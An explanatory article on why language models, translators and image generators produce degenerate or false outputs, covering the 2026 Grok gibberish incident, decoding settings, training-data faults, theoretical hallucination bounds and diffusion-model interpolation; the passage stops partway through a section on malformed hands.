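# Why neural networks produce bizarre outputs on ordinary inputs, and how to test for it

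## What is a degenerate output, and where can it arise?

A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers, called weights, rather than on rules written by a programmer. A training procedure runs the network on many examples and adjusts the weights until the outputs are close to the desired ones. Language models, the networks behind chatbots, learn to continue text. Image classifiers learn to label pictures, and image generators learn to make pictures from descriptions. On ordinary requests they mostly do what people expect, but occasionally they produce paragraphs of unrelated words, one sentence repeated over and over, a stray foreign word or a hand with six fingers. Bad training data, which people usually blame, causes some of these outputs, but a request also passes through many steps before it becomes a reply, and most of them can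 fail in their own way.

In August 2026 a user asked Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, for a PDF file. The reply began "match it without and your they and two for planets" and continued like that for several paragraphs, according to The American Bazaar's *Grok users report nonsensical responses from the chatbot* (2026). Another user typed "balls" and got an answer about scale designs and a horse. Gizmodo's *Grok Is Having a Hard Time*, which relays a report by the technology outlet TechCrunch, quotes another reply, which opened with the one-word sentence "skin." The complaints mostly concerned Grok Lite, a lighter version for quick answers, and users told TechCrunch that they first noticed the problem on Wednesday 19 August. The reports had stopped by Friday, and the mobile apps seem to have been unaffected, according to the Italian outlet TecnoAndroid's *Grok impazzisce sul web*.

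The official Grok account on X answered one complaint by calling the word salad a "rare temporary generation glitch". It pointed to a status page that showed every Grok service running normally and advised the user to start a fresh chat. That worked for many people, though some still got gibberish after refreshing the page. It is unclear whether the explanation is reliable. The American Bazaar presents it as a company statement, whereas Gizmodo treats it as the chatbot's own output and warns against asking a chatbot why it is malfunctioning. If Gizmodo is right, the "glitch" diagnosis is just more generated text. Nobody outside xAI has a confirmed explanation. The company gave no technical detail about the cause, the number of users affected or the component at fault, as TecnoAndroid notes, and TechCrunch could not reproduce the behaviour. OECD's *Grok Chatbot Malfunctions, Sends Gibberish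 Responses to Users* (2026), an entry in a public monitor of AI incidents, describes the bug as resolved, but its summary is AI-generated and also names no cause.

Two weeks later, on 3 September, an outage at a data centre in Memphis took Grok down for three and a half hours. This time the status page did list a "models outage", according to Engadget's *SpaceXAI apologizes for outage that affected Grok and other 'compute partners'* (2026) (xAI had by then become SpaceXAI). The page probably stayed clean during the earlier incident because it tracks only whether the service responds, and a server that promptly returns nonsense would pass that check. ChatGPT also produced nonsense in February 2024, when it sent people long, rambling messages and slipped unprompted into a mixture of Spanish and English, as Griffin reported in *ChatGPT has meltdown and starts sending alarming messages to users*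 (2024).

### Degenerate, false, refused or plain wrong

A degenerate output fails as an output of its kind, regardless of whether it is factually true. It repeats itself in a loop, is empty, is incoherent, or breaks the expected format.

Suppose someone asks a chatbot for the capital of Australia. "Sydney" is an ordinary wrong answer. A smooth paragraph on how parliament came to sit in Sydney, with an invented date, is a fluent falsehood, usually called a hallucination. "I can't help with that question" is a refusal, which is unwarranted here but intelligible. Two pages of "Canberra Canberra Canberra" are a degenerate output, even though they contain the correct answer.

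TecnoAndroid's *Grok impazzisce* observes that a string of disconnected words fools nobody, while a wrong date can fool any reader who has no means of checking it. Word salad is therefore easier to detect, since a reader can recognise it without knowing the right answer. This helps less when no person reads the reply, for instance when a company feeds a chatbot's output straight into another program. The article makes roughly the same point about people who have built Grok into their work and must now check every output.

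Some outputs are hard to classify as degenerate or not. Text can be grammatical but meaningless, which would put it somewhere between incoherence and falsehood. TecnoAndroid describes Grok's replies this way, although the published samples do not fit that description ("people stable stage right professional on steel" is not grammatical). A picture of a six-fingered hand may be sharp, well lit and otherwise acceptable, but the hand is still malformed. An empty reply may be a malfunction or a refusal whose wording a filter removed. A single foreign word may be the only degenerate part of an otherwise good answer. The classification also depends on the request, because a hundred repetitions of one word are correct if the user asked for them.

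In the Grok episode, a user also found that the source links in Grok's replies led to research sites on reinforcement learning (training by reward). These links were well formed and worked but went to the wrong place, so under the definition above they are plain wrong answers. Yet they may have had the same cause as the word salad. The definition sorts outputs by their visible symptoms, and one fault can produce both wrong answers and degenerate outputs.

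### From a request to a reply

To see where things can break, it helps to follow one request through a language model.

The software first cuts the text into tokens, which are words, pieces of words or symbols that the model reads and writes as single units. Each token has a number in a fixed list called the vocabulary. Common words tend to be single tokens, while a rarer word may take three or four. The network turns the token numbers into long lists of numbers, passes these through many layers of arithmetic, and ends with one raw score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. A high logit means that the token fits well after the preceding text.

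Logits can be any size, positive or negative, so a formula called softmax converts them into probabilities. If zᵢ is the logit of token i, its probability is

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

where the sum in the denominator runs over the whole vocabulary, and T is the temperature, a setting that the operator controls. At T = 1 the formula uses the logits as they stand.

A toy model has a vocabulary of three tokens, "mat", "chair" and "cheese". Given the text "The cat sat on the", it assigns them logits of 3, 2 and 0. The exponentials of these logits are about 20.1, 7.4 and 1, which add up to 28.5. Dividing each exponential by the total gives the probabilities in the T = 1 column below.

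| Next token | Logit | T = 0.5 | T = 1 | T = 2 | T = 1 with top-p 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| mat | 3 | 87.9% | 70.5% | 54.7% | 73.1% |
| chair | 2 | 11.9% | 25.9% | 33.1% | 26.9% |
| cheese | 0 | 0.2% | 3.5% | 12.2% | 0% |

The next step, decoding, picks one token. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, here "mat". This is the same as temperature zero, because the top token's share grows towards 100% as T shrinks towards zero. The alternative is to draw a token at random according to the probabilities. Temperature then matters a great deal, because low temperatures sharpen the distribution and high ones flatten it. The ratio between two tokens' probabilities is exp(gap / T), where the gap is the difference between their logits, so only these gaps matter. "Mat" is about 20 times as likely as "cheese" at T = 1 and only 4.5 times as likely at T = 2.

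Top-p sampling removes the least probable tokens before the draw. It ranks the tokens from most to least probable, keeps the shortest run from the top whose total probability reaches a set figure p, and rescales the probabilities of those tokens to total 100%. With p = 0.9 and T = 1, "mat" and "chair" together hold 96.5%, so "cheese" is removed. But if the software applies the temperature first, as many programs do, then at T = 2 "mat" and "chair" hold only 87.8%, less than the required 90%, so "cheese" stays in the draw. Raising the temperature may therefore weaken the filter even if the operator leaves p unchanged.

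The software appends the chosen token to the text, and the computation runs again on the longer input. If the draw gave "cheese" instead of "mat", the network next scores continuations of "The cat sat on the cheese", and every later token depends on that choice. The process ends when decoding picks a special end-of-reply token or the reply hits a length limit.

Small probabilities add up over this loop, so a setting that looks harmless for one token may cause trouble over a page. Real vocabularies contain tens or hundreds of thousands of tokens, nearly all of them unsuitable at any given point. If the unsuitable tokens have a combined probability of 0.1% at each step, the chance of drawing at least one in a 1,000-token reply is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%. Most such slips probably do no harm, because the rest of the context is sound and the text recovers.

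Softmax also makes the probabilities add up to 100%, even when the logits are garbage. Decoding then draws a token from this valid-looking distribution as usual, and no step stops to report an error unless someone has built in a separate check. A broken language model therefore tends to produce text rather than an error message.

The Grok samples are consistent with this picture but don't settle much. Their words are common and correctly spelt, which counts a little against a completely even draw from the vocabulary, since that would presumably also produce word fragments and foreign scripts. The accounts differ on when the nonsense began, a detail that would help explain it. TecnoAndroid describes replies that began sensibly and then became incoherent, which could mean that errors built up as the model's own output was fed back in as input. The PDF reply was nonsense from its first word,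 before there was any output to feed back. Both patterns may have occurred.

### Where a fault can enter

Six places in the making and running of a model can give rise to a degenerate output:

- The training data. In pretraining, the first stage of training, a language model learns to predict text from a large corpus, and it can learn to reproduce whatever garbled or duplicated material the corpus contains.
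- The objective and the architecture. The objective is the score that training improves. For a language model in pretraining it measures how much probability the network gives to the token that actually comes next in the corpus, and a good score on single tokens does not guarantee a good page. The architecture is the layout of the computation, which can make some tasks awkward however good the data are.
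- Post-training, the later stages that turn a text predictor into an assistant, by example and by reward. If an odd habit happens to earn reward, training strengthens it.
- The input. A request may be unlike anything in the training set, or may contain some small detail to which the network responds out of all proportion.
- Decoding. A high temperature lets in improbable tokens, while greedy decoding can run into a repetition loop, in which the same token or passage recurs and the model does not stop by itself.
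- The serving stack, meaning the hardware, compiler, numerical routines and routing that run a trained model for its users. A bug here can corrupt token selection, so that a healthy network appears to write nonsense.

The data, the objective, the architecture and post-training shape the model before release, and their effects are stored in its weights. Faults from these sources should recur whenever the same model gets the same input under the same settings. Decoding and the serving stack run again for every request, so faults there can come and go while the weights stay the same. From what users saw, the Grok problem affected some of them, mainly on one version, for a few days. That pattern looks more like a temporary decoding or serving fault than a bad training corpus. The evidence is weak, however, because xAI might also have put a faulty new version of the model behind Grok Lite and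 then withdrawn it, which would look much the same from outside.

Three further terms describe faults in the data and in the input, and image classification gives the simplest examples.

A data quality fault is a false, noisy, mismatched or needlessly duplicated training example, such as a photograph of a wolf labeled "husky".

An out-of-distribution input is a kind of input that was rare or absent in training, even if it looks ordinary to a person. If every cow in the training photographs stands in a green field, a photograph of a cow on a beach is out of distribution.

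Adversarial sensitivity means that a small input change that should not matter produces a large change in the output. For example, altering a photograph's pixel values too slightly for the eye to notice can change a classifier's label from "cat" to "toaster".

The phrase "bad training data" is somewhat misleading for the cow on the beach. Every photograph in that training set could be sharp, genuine and correctly labelled, but the set has no beaches in it. One can call that a defect of the data, but cleaning the examples will not fix it, and adding beaches would still leave out cows in snow, cows in car parks and any other setting nobody thought to photograph.

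## How much do faults in the training data explain?

A language model gets all its words from its training text, so in one sense the data explain everything it writes, including its good answers. A more useful claim, because it could be proved wrong, is that changing only the training data makes bizarre outputs more or less frequent. Researchers have tested this, and most of the results support it, but the text that caused the trouble was often not "bad" in any ordinary sense.

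This section distinguishes four defects in training examples. A false example is a clean, well-written sentence that states something untrue. A noisy example is damaged text, such as a badly scanned page. A mismatched example pairs an input with the wrong output, such as a German sentence with the English translation of a different sentence, though each half may be perfect. A duplicated example is fine in itself but occurs hundreds of times. Missing coverage, such as the lack of beaches in the cow photographs, is a fault in the dataset as a whole, not in any single example.

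Different faults in the training data need different remedies. Checking facts, for instance, does not remove duplicates. The faults should also produce different symptoms. A model that learns from false sentences should write fluent falsehoods, so false examples are unlikely to explain incoherent text.

### Google Translate's prophecies

*Google Translate's AI Is Rendering Gibberish Into Spooky Religious Prophecies* (Kelleher, 2018) reported that users of a Reddit forum were collecting strange religious messages from Google Translate in July 2018. According to the technology site Motherboard, typing "dog" 19 times and translating it from Maori into English produced a warning that the "Doomsday Clock is three minutes at twelve" and that Jesus would soon return. Strings of "ag", translated from Somali, produced references to cubits and the "sons of Gershon", both of which appear in the Old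 Testament.

Two outside researchers offered Motherboard an explanation. Alexander Rush of Harvard said that a neural translation system learns to produce something resembling human language whatever the input, so very unfamiliar input may yield fluent text unrelated to it. Sean Colbath of BBN Technologies pointed out that Somali, Hawaiian and Maori have little translated text, whereas the Bible exists in many languages, so scripture could make up much of the training material. Google declined to say whether it did. In January 2019 the head of Google Translate, Macduff Hughes, largely confirmed the guess in The Verge's *Google's head of translation on fighting bias in language*. He said that when given gibberish, the models produce something common in the target-language training text, which for small languages is often religious.

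Hughes knew the data, but he said "usually" and gave no figures. Gibberish can also produce dull technical prose, as well as scripture. Language Log's *The standard deduckling* reports that around 2020 Google Translate identified a long string of vowels as Hawaiian and translated it as a loop about "the values of the data". Google may have retrained the system by then, so this doesn't contradict Hughes.

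None of the four defects fits this case well. Bible translations are careful work, and their verses are easy to pair up correctly. But the corpus held little else in these languages, and presumably no strings of the word "dog". Hughes added that a system trained on legal documents would have produced legalese. If so, removing the scripture would have changed the wording of the nonsense without preventing it.

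### Mismatched pairs and memorised sentences

There is direct evidence that mismatched sentence pairs in the training data cause degenerate translations. Raunak, Menezes and Junczys-Dowmunt (2021), in *The Curious Case of Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation*, started with 160,000 German–English sentence pairs. For each of four patterns of mismatch, they added 21,000 wrong pairs to this set, trained a separate model, and judged its translations of 21 test sentences by hand. The results for German into English were as follows (BLEU measures overlap with a human translation on a separate, ordinary test set).

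| Wrong pairs added | Result on the 21 sentences | BLEU |
|---|---|---|
| None | No detached translations | 33.65 |
| 21,000 German sentences, each with a different unrelated English one | 7 detached | 33.75 |
| 21,000 German sentences sharing 21 English ones | 9 detached, 8 of them exact copies of a training sentence | 33.26 |
| 21 German sentences, each with 1,000 different English ones | 16 looping | 34.03 |
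| 21 German sentences, each with one wrong English one, 1,000 times over | The wrong sentences, reproduced exactly | 33.89 |

The model whose wrong pairs shared 21 English sentences turned a sentence about avoiding an unpleasant situation into one about a football player's victory. The model trained on 1,000 different translations of each of 21 German sentences kept repeating "the us" and "in the past". A likely reason is that a thousand contradictory translations of a German sentence don't indicate which one to write, so the model defaults to phrases that are common in English generally. Raunak and colleagues similarly propose that this pattern makes the text-writing half of the network unstable, but they did not test the mechanism. The link between pattern and symptom also held in the other direction, but more weakly, with 10 looping translations out of 21.

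The BLEU column may matter more in practice, because the model that looped on 16 of 21 sentences had the highest BLEU score of the five. Someone who looked only at this standard test would have chosen that model.

In a second experiment, the researchers trained ten models on random subsets of the original corpus and measured how much better the models translated a sentence when it was in their training subset than when it was not. A large gap means that the model had memorised the sentence pair. They then put a single common word in front of the German sentence. The model produced an unrelated translation at least once for 51 of the 100 most memorised sentences, against 1 of 100 random ones. The difference depends on how memorisation is scored, and with an all-or-nothing score it shrinks to 8 against 4.

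Many of the memorised pairs look odd but not wrong. One is "mjam, mjam, mjam, mjam", correctly rendered as "gobble, gobble, gobble, gobble". The corpus also had real mismatches before anyone added noise. In one, a German line meaning "and we had no idea where he was" is paired with an English sentence about solving a technological problem. That pair had a very low memorisation score, so searching for memorised pairs would miss some bad ones.

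These models were small, with 42 million weights, and about 12% of their training pairs were deliberately wrong. *Understanding and Detecting Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation via Model Introspection (2023)* notes that detached translations are infrequent on naturally occurring text, so researchers often provoke them with altered inputs. The experiments therefore show that mismatched pairs can cause these failures, but not how many of the failures in a working translation service they cause.

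Training on text that another model wrote can multiply such faults. Developers do this to save labour or to train a smaller model. Raunak and colleagues had their models translate the original German sentences again and counted suspect translations with an automatic filter. The human-made corpus had 41, the version from a model trained without added noise had 120, and the version from the model trained on wrong pairs that shared 21 English sentences had 688. The filter is approximate and misses most loops. The researchers also did not train another model on the output, so the harm to a second generation is an inference from these counts.

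### Does repetitive text make repetitive models?

Repetition loops have the best experimental evidence. *Repetition In Repetition Out* (Li, Lan and colleagues, 2023) measures repetition by counting pairs of neighbouring words. A text with N pairs, U of them distinct, scores 1 − U/N. "The cat sat on the cat sat" has six pairs, four of them distinct, so it scores 33%.

The researchers took five collections of text, including Wikipedia articles, legal opinions and scientific papers, and used this score to divide each into six parts with equal word counts. They then trained a separate copy of GPT-2, a language model from 2019, on each part and generated text from it with greedy decoding. Within each collection, models trained on more repetitive text produced more repetitive output. The models also amplified the repetition, by more than ten times in the researchers' estimate.

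Sorting doesn't isolate the effect of repetition, because repetitive documents, such as a legal opinion that keeps restating one clause, can also differ from others in subject and style. So Li and colleagues ran a second experiment on complete datasets. A language model uses earlier words through a mechanism called attention. During training, they blocked attention to a random 60% of the repeated word pairs. As a control, they blocked the same number of words chosen at random. The table gives the repetition score of the generated text.

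| Dataset | Normal training | Random words blocked | Repeated words blocked | Human text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikitext-103 (Wikipedia) | 47.1% | 38.3% | 9.8% | 3.6% |
| FreeLaw (legal opinions) | 51.7% | 38.8% | 10.2% | 2.8% |
| OpenWebText2 (web pages) | 74.0% | 63.4% | 25.2% | 4.5% |

The effect is large, and the control shows that not just any blocking would produce it. But blocking also made the models worse at predicting real text. On Wikitext-103, their perplexity (a measure of prediction error, where lower is better) rose from 22.0 to 28.3.

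This doesn't clearly show that the training data is at fault. The second experiment kept all of the training text but changed what the network could learn from it. The result could equally mean that GPT-2 loops because it has learned to copy from its own context, and that the blocking stopped it from learning this. The repetitions in the text were not mistakes, either. In a sample of 300, almost half were grammatical (articles, conjunctions and so on), and about a quarter came from the subject, as when an article about a species of lobster keeps naming it. Removing them all would produce text that no person would write.

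A related theory places the cause in language itself. Fu, Lam and colleagues (2020), in *A Theoretical Analysis of the Repetition Problem in Text Generation*, studied a simplified model that chooses each word by looking only at the word before. Let Bᵢⱼ be the probability that word j follows word i. The inflow of word j is then

inflow(j) = Σᵢ Bᵢⱼ

that is, the sum of its probabilities after every possible preceding word. The probabilities after any one word add up to at most 1, so the average inflow is also at most 1. A word with an inflow of 50 is a place to which many paths lead, and a text that leaves it soon comes back and may set off down the same path again. Frequency is something else, because a word can be common and still follow only a few others.

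Fu and colleagues prove only that an upper limit on repetition rises with inflow. A higher limit allows more repetition but doesn't require it. To extend the result to real models, they assume that earlier words only slightly change the predictions, which is hard to accept for a model that reads whole pages. To reduce repetition, they merged high-inflow word pairs into single units. When Li and colleagues repeated this on Wikitext-103, merging all such pairs lowered the repetition score from 47.1% to 41.9%. Merging only the pairs that recur within a sentence lowered it nearly as much, to 43.6%, although it affected about a quarter as many words. Merging an equal number of high-inflow pairs chosen at random raised the score to 52.4%, so recurrence seems to matter more than inflow.

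Duplicate documents in the training data can also make a model worse. Hernandez, Brown and colleagues (2022), in *Scaling Laws and Interpretability of Learning from Repeated Data*, trained models on text that was 90% unique and filled the remaining 10% with many copies of a small sample. When the sample was 0.1% of the data and occurred 100 times, a model with 800 million weights predicted new text only about as well as a model half its size. The damage was small when the sample was repeated only a few times, or when a tiny sample was repeated a great many times.

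They explain this with arithmetic about the training objective, which is the average error per token. An 800-million-weight model has a prediction error of about 2.0 per token, and a model half as large about 2.2. Suppose the larger model uses half its capacity to memorise the duplicates, which make up 10% of the training data, and its error on them falls to zero. Its average error is then 0.9 × 2.2 + 0.1 × 0 = 1.98, slightly lower than before, even though its error on everything else has risen to 2.2. The damage peaks when the repeated sample is small enough to memorise but large enough to take up much of the network.

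Duplicates damaged copying most. When they made up 3% of the training data and were repeated at the most harmful rate, a model could copy a repeated paragraph only as well as a normal model up to three times smaller. Its general performance fell at most to that of a model 15% smaller. The researchers traced part of this to induction heads, small circuits that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and predict whatever followed it. When trained without duplicates, one very small model gave the token "ters" a probability above 97% after "Pot" in the last three mentions of the Potters. Training with duplicates lowered that probability to below 4%.

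Hernandez and colleagues measured how well models predicted existing text, not what the models generated, so their result doesn't prove that duplicates cause loops. If anything, a model that is bad at copying should be less able to repeat itself. Natural repetition within a document seems to teach models to copy, while mass duplication across documents seems to damage that ability, so advice to "remove repetition from the data" conflates two things with different effects.

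### Same corpus, different behaviour

If the training text alone determined how prone a model is to loops, two models of similar size trained on the same text should be about equally prone to them. Vera Zúñiga (2026), in *What a Cross-Model Fixed-Point Census Can and Cannot Arbitrate About Repetition*, examined 17 existing models with this in mind. He started each model from 96 random pairs of tokens. At each step, he added the model's most probable next token and dropped the oldest of the three. He then counted how many starts ended with one token repeating forever.

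Four model families in the sample were trained on the same public corpus, the Pile. In Pythia-410M, 45.8% of starts ended in a self-repeating token, compared with 1.0% in Mamba-370M. Mamba's different architecture does not seem to explain the gap, because GPT-Neo is a transformer from the same laboratory as Pythia and behaves like Mamba. Its 125-million-weight version scored 5.2%, against 43.2% for Pythia-160M. In the larger GPT-Neo models, more than half of the paths end at the line-break token, as do many of Pythia's, but they almost never stay there. Vera Zúñiga suggests that the corpus determines where the paths lead, and something else about the trained network determines whether they stay there.

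A version of Pythia trained on a copy of the Pile with near-duplicates removed scored 42.7%, hardly different from 45.8%. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the cleaned corpus was smaller and the model went through it about one and a half times, which brought repetition back in. The results also counted against the inflow theory. The end tokens did have high inflow, but mostly because they are common words, and only 1 model in 13 had an end token whose inflow exceeded that of most equally frequent tokens.

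Vera Zúñiga is an independent researcher working alone, and his study is observational. The model families differ in their tokenizers, training schedules and other choices, any of which might be responsible. He used no prompts, though he reports that nine tokens of preceding text are enough to change a model's result. His window was only two tokens wide, and with a 16-token window the self-repeating endings vanished in four of the six models he tried. The census is therefore weak evidence of how often Pythia or Mamba would loop for a user, and he says it cannot refute the experiments of Li and colleagues. Still, it makes it hard to believe that the corpus alone determines whether a model loops.

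### What would count against the data

A fault in the training data leaves traces we can look for. Odd content in the output should have a recognisable source in the corpus, as the cubits did. Errors should be most common in the languages or subjects where the examples are poor, and models trained on the same corpus should tend to share them. The errors should also persist until the weights change, and retraining on corrected text should reduce them.

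The best evidence that the training data did not cause a fault is a normal answer from the same weights, given the same request and settings, on another day or another machine. A model trained on the same text that lacks the fault is weaker evidence, since the data may cause the fault only in combination with something else. A fault that remains after the suspect examples are removed from the training data also points to another cause. For most commercial systems, an outsider can attempt only the first of these comparisons, and only if the company hasn't replaced the model without announcing it.

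If a fault appears or disappears when the user adds one word, that doesn't show whether it comes from the training data or only from sensitivity to the input. The memorised German sentences broke in exactly this way, and the cause was a handful of rare examples in the training set.

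## Which errors would remain if the training data were perfect?

A finite training set omits many facts and possible pictures, so a model trained on it would still make mistakes even if every example were true, clean, correctly matched and free of needless copies. Some facts occur too rarely to learn. Networks also tend to learn smooth functions even where the right answer changes abruptly, and some network architectures add a pattern to whatever they produce. A worked-out theory or a clean experiment supports each of these three sources of error, but the list is not complete, since models with equal test scores can also behave differently in use.

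### Facts that appear only once

Some facts follow from rules, such as which of two numbers is larger. Others are arbitrary, such as what a particular woman ate for lunch last Tuesday and where. People often write sentences about arbitrary facts, so a model that imitates ordinary text well will write them too. But far more combinations of person, dish and restaurant are false than true, so nearly every new sentence of this kind is false.

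Kalai and Vempala (2024), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, worked out how often this must happen. They started from a statistical estimate that goes back to Alan Turing. A birdwatcher has logged 100 birds, 20 of which are the only one of their species on the list. About one in five of the next birds should then belong to a species not yet on the list. In the same way, the share of facts that occur exactly once in a training text estimates how much of the world's writing concerns facts that the text lacks. For at least 99% of training sets,

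false-statement rate ≥ M − C − 300 × (F / H) − 7 / √n

M is the number of facts that occur exactly once, divided by the number of training documents, n. F is the number of true facts of the relevant kind, and H is the number of plausible but false alternatives.

C is the model's miscalibration. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 30% of the days for which she forecasts a 30% chance. A language model is calibrated if all the claims that it produces with roughly the same probability occur in real text with that probability on average. C measures the total discrepancy between the model's probabilities and those averages, from 0 to 1.

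Suppose 1,000 documents each report one lunch, and 200 of those lunches appear in no other document, so M is 20%. Suppose also that the model is perfectly calibrated and that there are a million false lunches for every true one, which makes the third term negligible. The last term is 7/√1,000, or 22%, so the bound is negative and therefore uninformative. With a million documents and the same 20% share, the last term shrinks to 0.7%, and at least 19.3% of the model's lunch reports must be false. If the model's calibration is off by five percentage points, that minimum drops to 14.3%.

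The proof assumes that the training text is entirely true, that each document contains at most one fact, and that the documents are independent samples from a world that doesn't change. It also assumes that, after training, every unseen claim is equally likely to be true. This last assumption fails for people with predictable habits. If someone eats the same lunch every day, a model can learn the pattern and guess correctly. Kalai and Vempala also prove a version that relaxes this assumption.

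Facts that appear often, such as Einstein's birthday, do not count towards M, so the bound doesn't imply any errors about them. The same applies to titles of books and articles, since a real title usually appears in many places, such as its author's CV and several indexes. Chatbots are still notorious for inventing titles, and Kalai and Vempala conclude that these invented references must have another cause, perhaps the model's limited capacity. They also show that the bound for facts that appear once couldn't be much higher in general. A program that recites memorised facts 80% of the time, and otherwise picks an unseen claim at random, is almost perfectly calibrated and makes false statements at most 20% of the time.

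Removing duplicates from a corpus may raise M, since it could leave some facts with a single mention. If so, fixing this fault in the data would slightly increase an error that faulty data doesn't cause.

### Writing is at least as hard as judging

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, generalize this result in an argument that also covers prompts and the answer "I don't know". They turn any language model into a classifier that labels text as valid or erroneous. Let E be the number of possible erroneous texts and V the number of valid ones. The classifier labels a text valid if the model's probability of producing it is above 1/E. Half of the test set is real, valid text, and the other half is errors drawn from all E with equal probability.

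The judge can fail in two ways. If it accepts an error, the model produces that error with a probability above 1/E, more than twice its share of the exam, which is 1/(2E). If it rejects valid texts, the model gives each of them a probability of at most 1/E, or V/E for all of them together. A calibrated model must still put about as much probability on low-probability texts as real writing does, and since valid texts can absorb only V/E of it, the rest goes to errors. Together, the two cases give

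error rate ≥ 2 × (judge's failure rate) − V/E − δ

where δ is the gap between the share of real text and the share of model output that lies above the threshold. Pretraining tends to make δ small. If the gap were large, simply rescaling the model's probabilities would improve its training score.

If the training text omits a person's birthday, no judge can tell the right date from the 364 wrong ones. If 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once, Kalai and colleagues expect a pretrained model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong, before the correction terms in their theorem. With those terms included, the guaranteed minimum is just under 8% for a million training examples and 18% for about 100 million. This still improves on the earlier bound, which guarantees nothing for birthdays because it subtracts 300/364, or about 82%, from the 20%.

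The same inequality applies when the judge is poor for other reasons. A trigram model predicts each word from the two before it, so it can't use the "She" or "He" at the start of a sentence to choose between "her mind" and "his mind" after "completely out of". If the two openings are equally likely, it is wrong at least half the time. In ten trials, the language model DeepSeek-V3 counted two or three Ds in "DEEPSEEK". A related model that spells the word out before answering, DeepSeek-R1, correctly counted one. Kalai and colleagues think the two had similar training data, which would make the miscount a weakness of the model rather than the data. They list other causes of error separately: problems that no computer can solve quickly, such as breaking a cipher; prompts unlike the training text; and errors in the training text. Errors caused by bad data therefore add to a minimum that would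 exist even if the data were perfect.

The minimum error rate applies only to models that have just finished pretraining. A program that answers only from a table of correct answers and a calculator, and otherwise says "I don't know", never makes a false statement, but it is a badly calibrated model of language. Later training can make a chatbot behave somewhat more like this program. Kalai and colleagues argue that common tests discourage this, because nine of the ten they examined give no credit for "I don't know", so guessing always has a better expected score.

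### Can enough data make such errors negligible?

A separate 2024 proof by Xu and colleagues seems more pessimistic. They number all possible computer programs, then define the "correct" answers so that each program fails on infinitely many questions. The result applies to every language model, whatever its design or data.

Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, reply that an infinite set of questions can still have a tiny probability of being asked. For example, a model might fail on every question longer than a million characters. There are infinitely many such questions, but people hardly ever ask them. They prove that the probability of error can be brought as close to zero as one likes, given enough good training data, a suitable algorithm and prior knowledge of how long the inputs tend to be.

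This is a good answer to Xu and colleagues, but not to Kalai and Vempala. Suzuki and colleagues set aside Kalai and Vempala's bound because they misread it as concerning training data whose distribution differs from the real world's. The proof draws its training documents from the same distribution that the model should match. The two results are still compatible, because more data lowers the bound if it turns facts seen once into facts seen several times. Whether that happens depends on the kind of fact, and Kalai and Vempala note that in many collections a constant share of items appears exactly once, however large the collection grows.

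These theorems concern plausible falsehoods, so none of them predicts gibberish. Kalai and colleagues leave nonsensical text out of their main analysis. They note that the proof still holds if nonsense is counted as an error, but the inequality then gives a minimum for falsehoods and nonsense combined and doesn't show how much is nonsense. Kalai and Vempala remark that trigram models are well calibrated word by word and mostly produce gibberish. The Grok replies therefore need another explanation, such as improbable tokens drawn by sampling.

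### Pictures that belong to neither group

Image generators have a source of error that produces malformed outputs. Many are diffusion models, which turn noise into an image step by step. In training, the software adds random noise to real images, and the network learns to estimate that noise. To make a new image, the software starts from pure noise and removes a little of the estimated noise at each step. The estimate gives a direction, called the score, from the current noisy image towards more probable ones. For a single number x, the score is the slope of the logarithm of the probability density, s(x) = d log p(x) / dx.

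Suppose that the "images" are single numbers, half of them close to 1 and half close to 2, with a standard deviation of 0.05 around each. Values near 1.5 almost never occur. Once the noise is gone, the correct score jumps from about −189 at 1.49, a strong push down towards 1, to about +189 at 1.51, an equally strong push up towards 2. The network would have to learn an almost vertical jump to match these scores, but it usually learns a gentler slope. The push is weak in the middle of that slope, so a number that lands there may still be in the gap when sampling ends.

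Aithal, Maini and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Understanding Hallucinations in Diffusion Models through Mode Interpolation*. They trained a model on 50,000 numbers clustered around 1, 2 and 3, then generated 100 million more. Some fell in the gaps between clusters, where there was no training data. The share in the gaps fell with more training data and with more denoising steps. When the researchers moved the third cluster from 3 to 4, far fewer samples fell in the wider gap. They then replaced the network's score with the correct one, which they could calculate because they had designed the data. The samples in the gaps disappeared, which is strong evidence that the smoothing causes them, at least in this toy case.

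The next dataset had small black-and-white pictures divided into three columns. A triangle could appear in the first column, a square in the second and a pentagon in the third, each with a probability of one half. No training picture had two of the same shape, but about 5% of the generated pictures did. Blending pixels would produce a grey smudge, so if these errors come from interpolation, it must take place in the network's internal representation. Aithal and colleagues support this with a two-dimensional map of that representation, where the pictures with two squares lie between two groups of normal ones. Such maps distort distances, so this is weaker evidence than the replaced score. When the researchers trained new models on the output of earlier ones, the share of impossible pictures rose with each generation.

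Finally, they trained a model on 5,000 sharp photographs of hands against a plain white background. The model still drew hands with missing fingers or with six to eight. People often attribute extra fingers to hands being small and half hidden behind objects in ordinary photographs, but the hands in this dataset were neither. Of about 130 generated hands that the researchers labelled, 40 had the wrong number of fingers, though they do not say that the sample was random.

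The malformed hands show that training on clean photographs doesn't prevent every error. We don't know whether interpolation causes them, because the decisive test requires the correct score, which nobody can calculate for hands. Aithal and colleagues call interpolation a potential hypothesis for large image generators.

### What later work adds about fingers

Later experiments support the link between smoothing and impossible samples, but leave much about fingers unexplained. Bhosale, Devulapally and colleagues (2026), in *Score-Control for Hallucination Reduction in Diffusion Models*, made the learned score smoother on purpose, either by penalising large weights or by training on less data. Both changes put more samples in the gaps between clusters of numbers. They also proved a lower limit on the model's probability density at a distance d from the real data:

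p(x) ≥ B × exp(−S × d − L × d² / 2)

B is the lowest density at the edge of the data, S is the largest size of the score, and L is the fastest rate at which the score can change. A smoother score has a smaller L, which raises the limit. The formula is a better guide to the direction of the effect than to its size, because a limit above zero can still be tiny. On a hands dataset, the error in the score accounted for 44% of the variation in malformed samples. Across several datasets, a training method that discourages smoothness removed at most about a quarter of the impossible samples.

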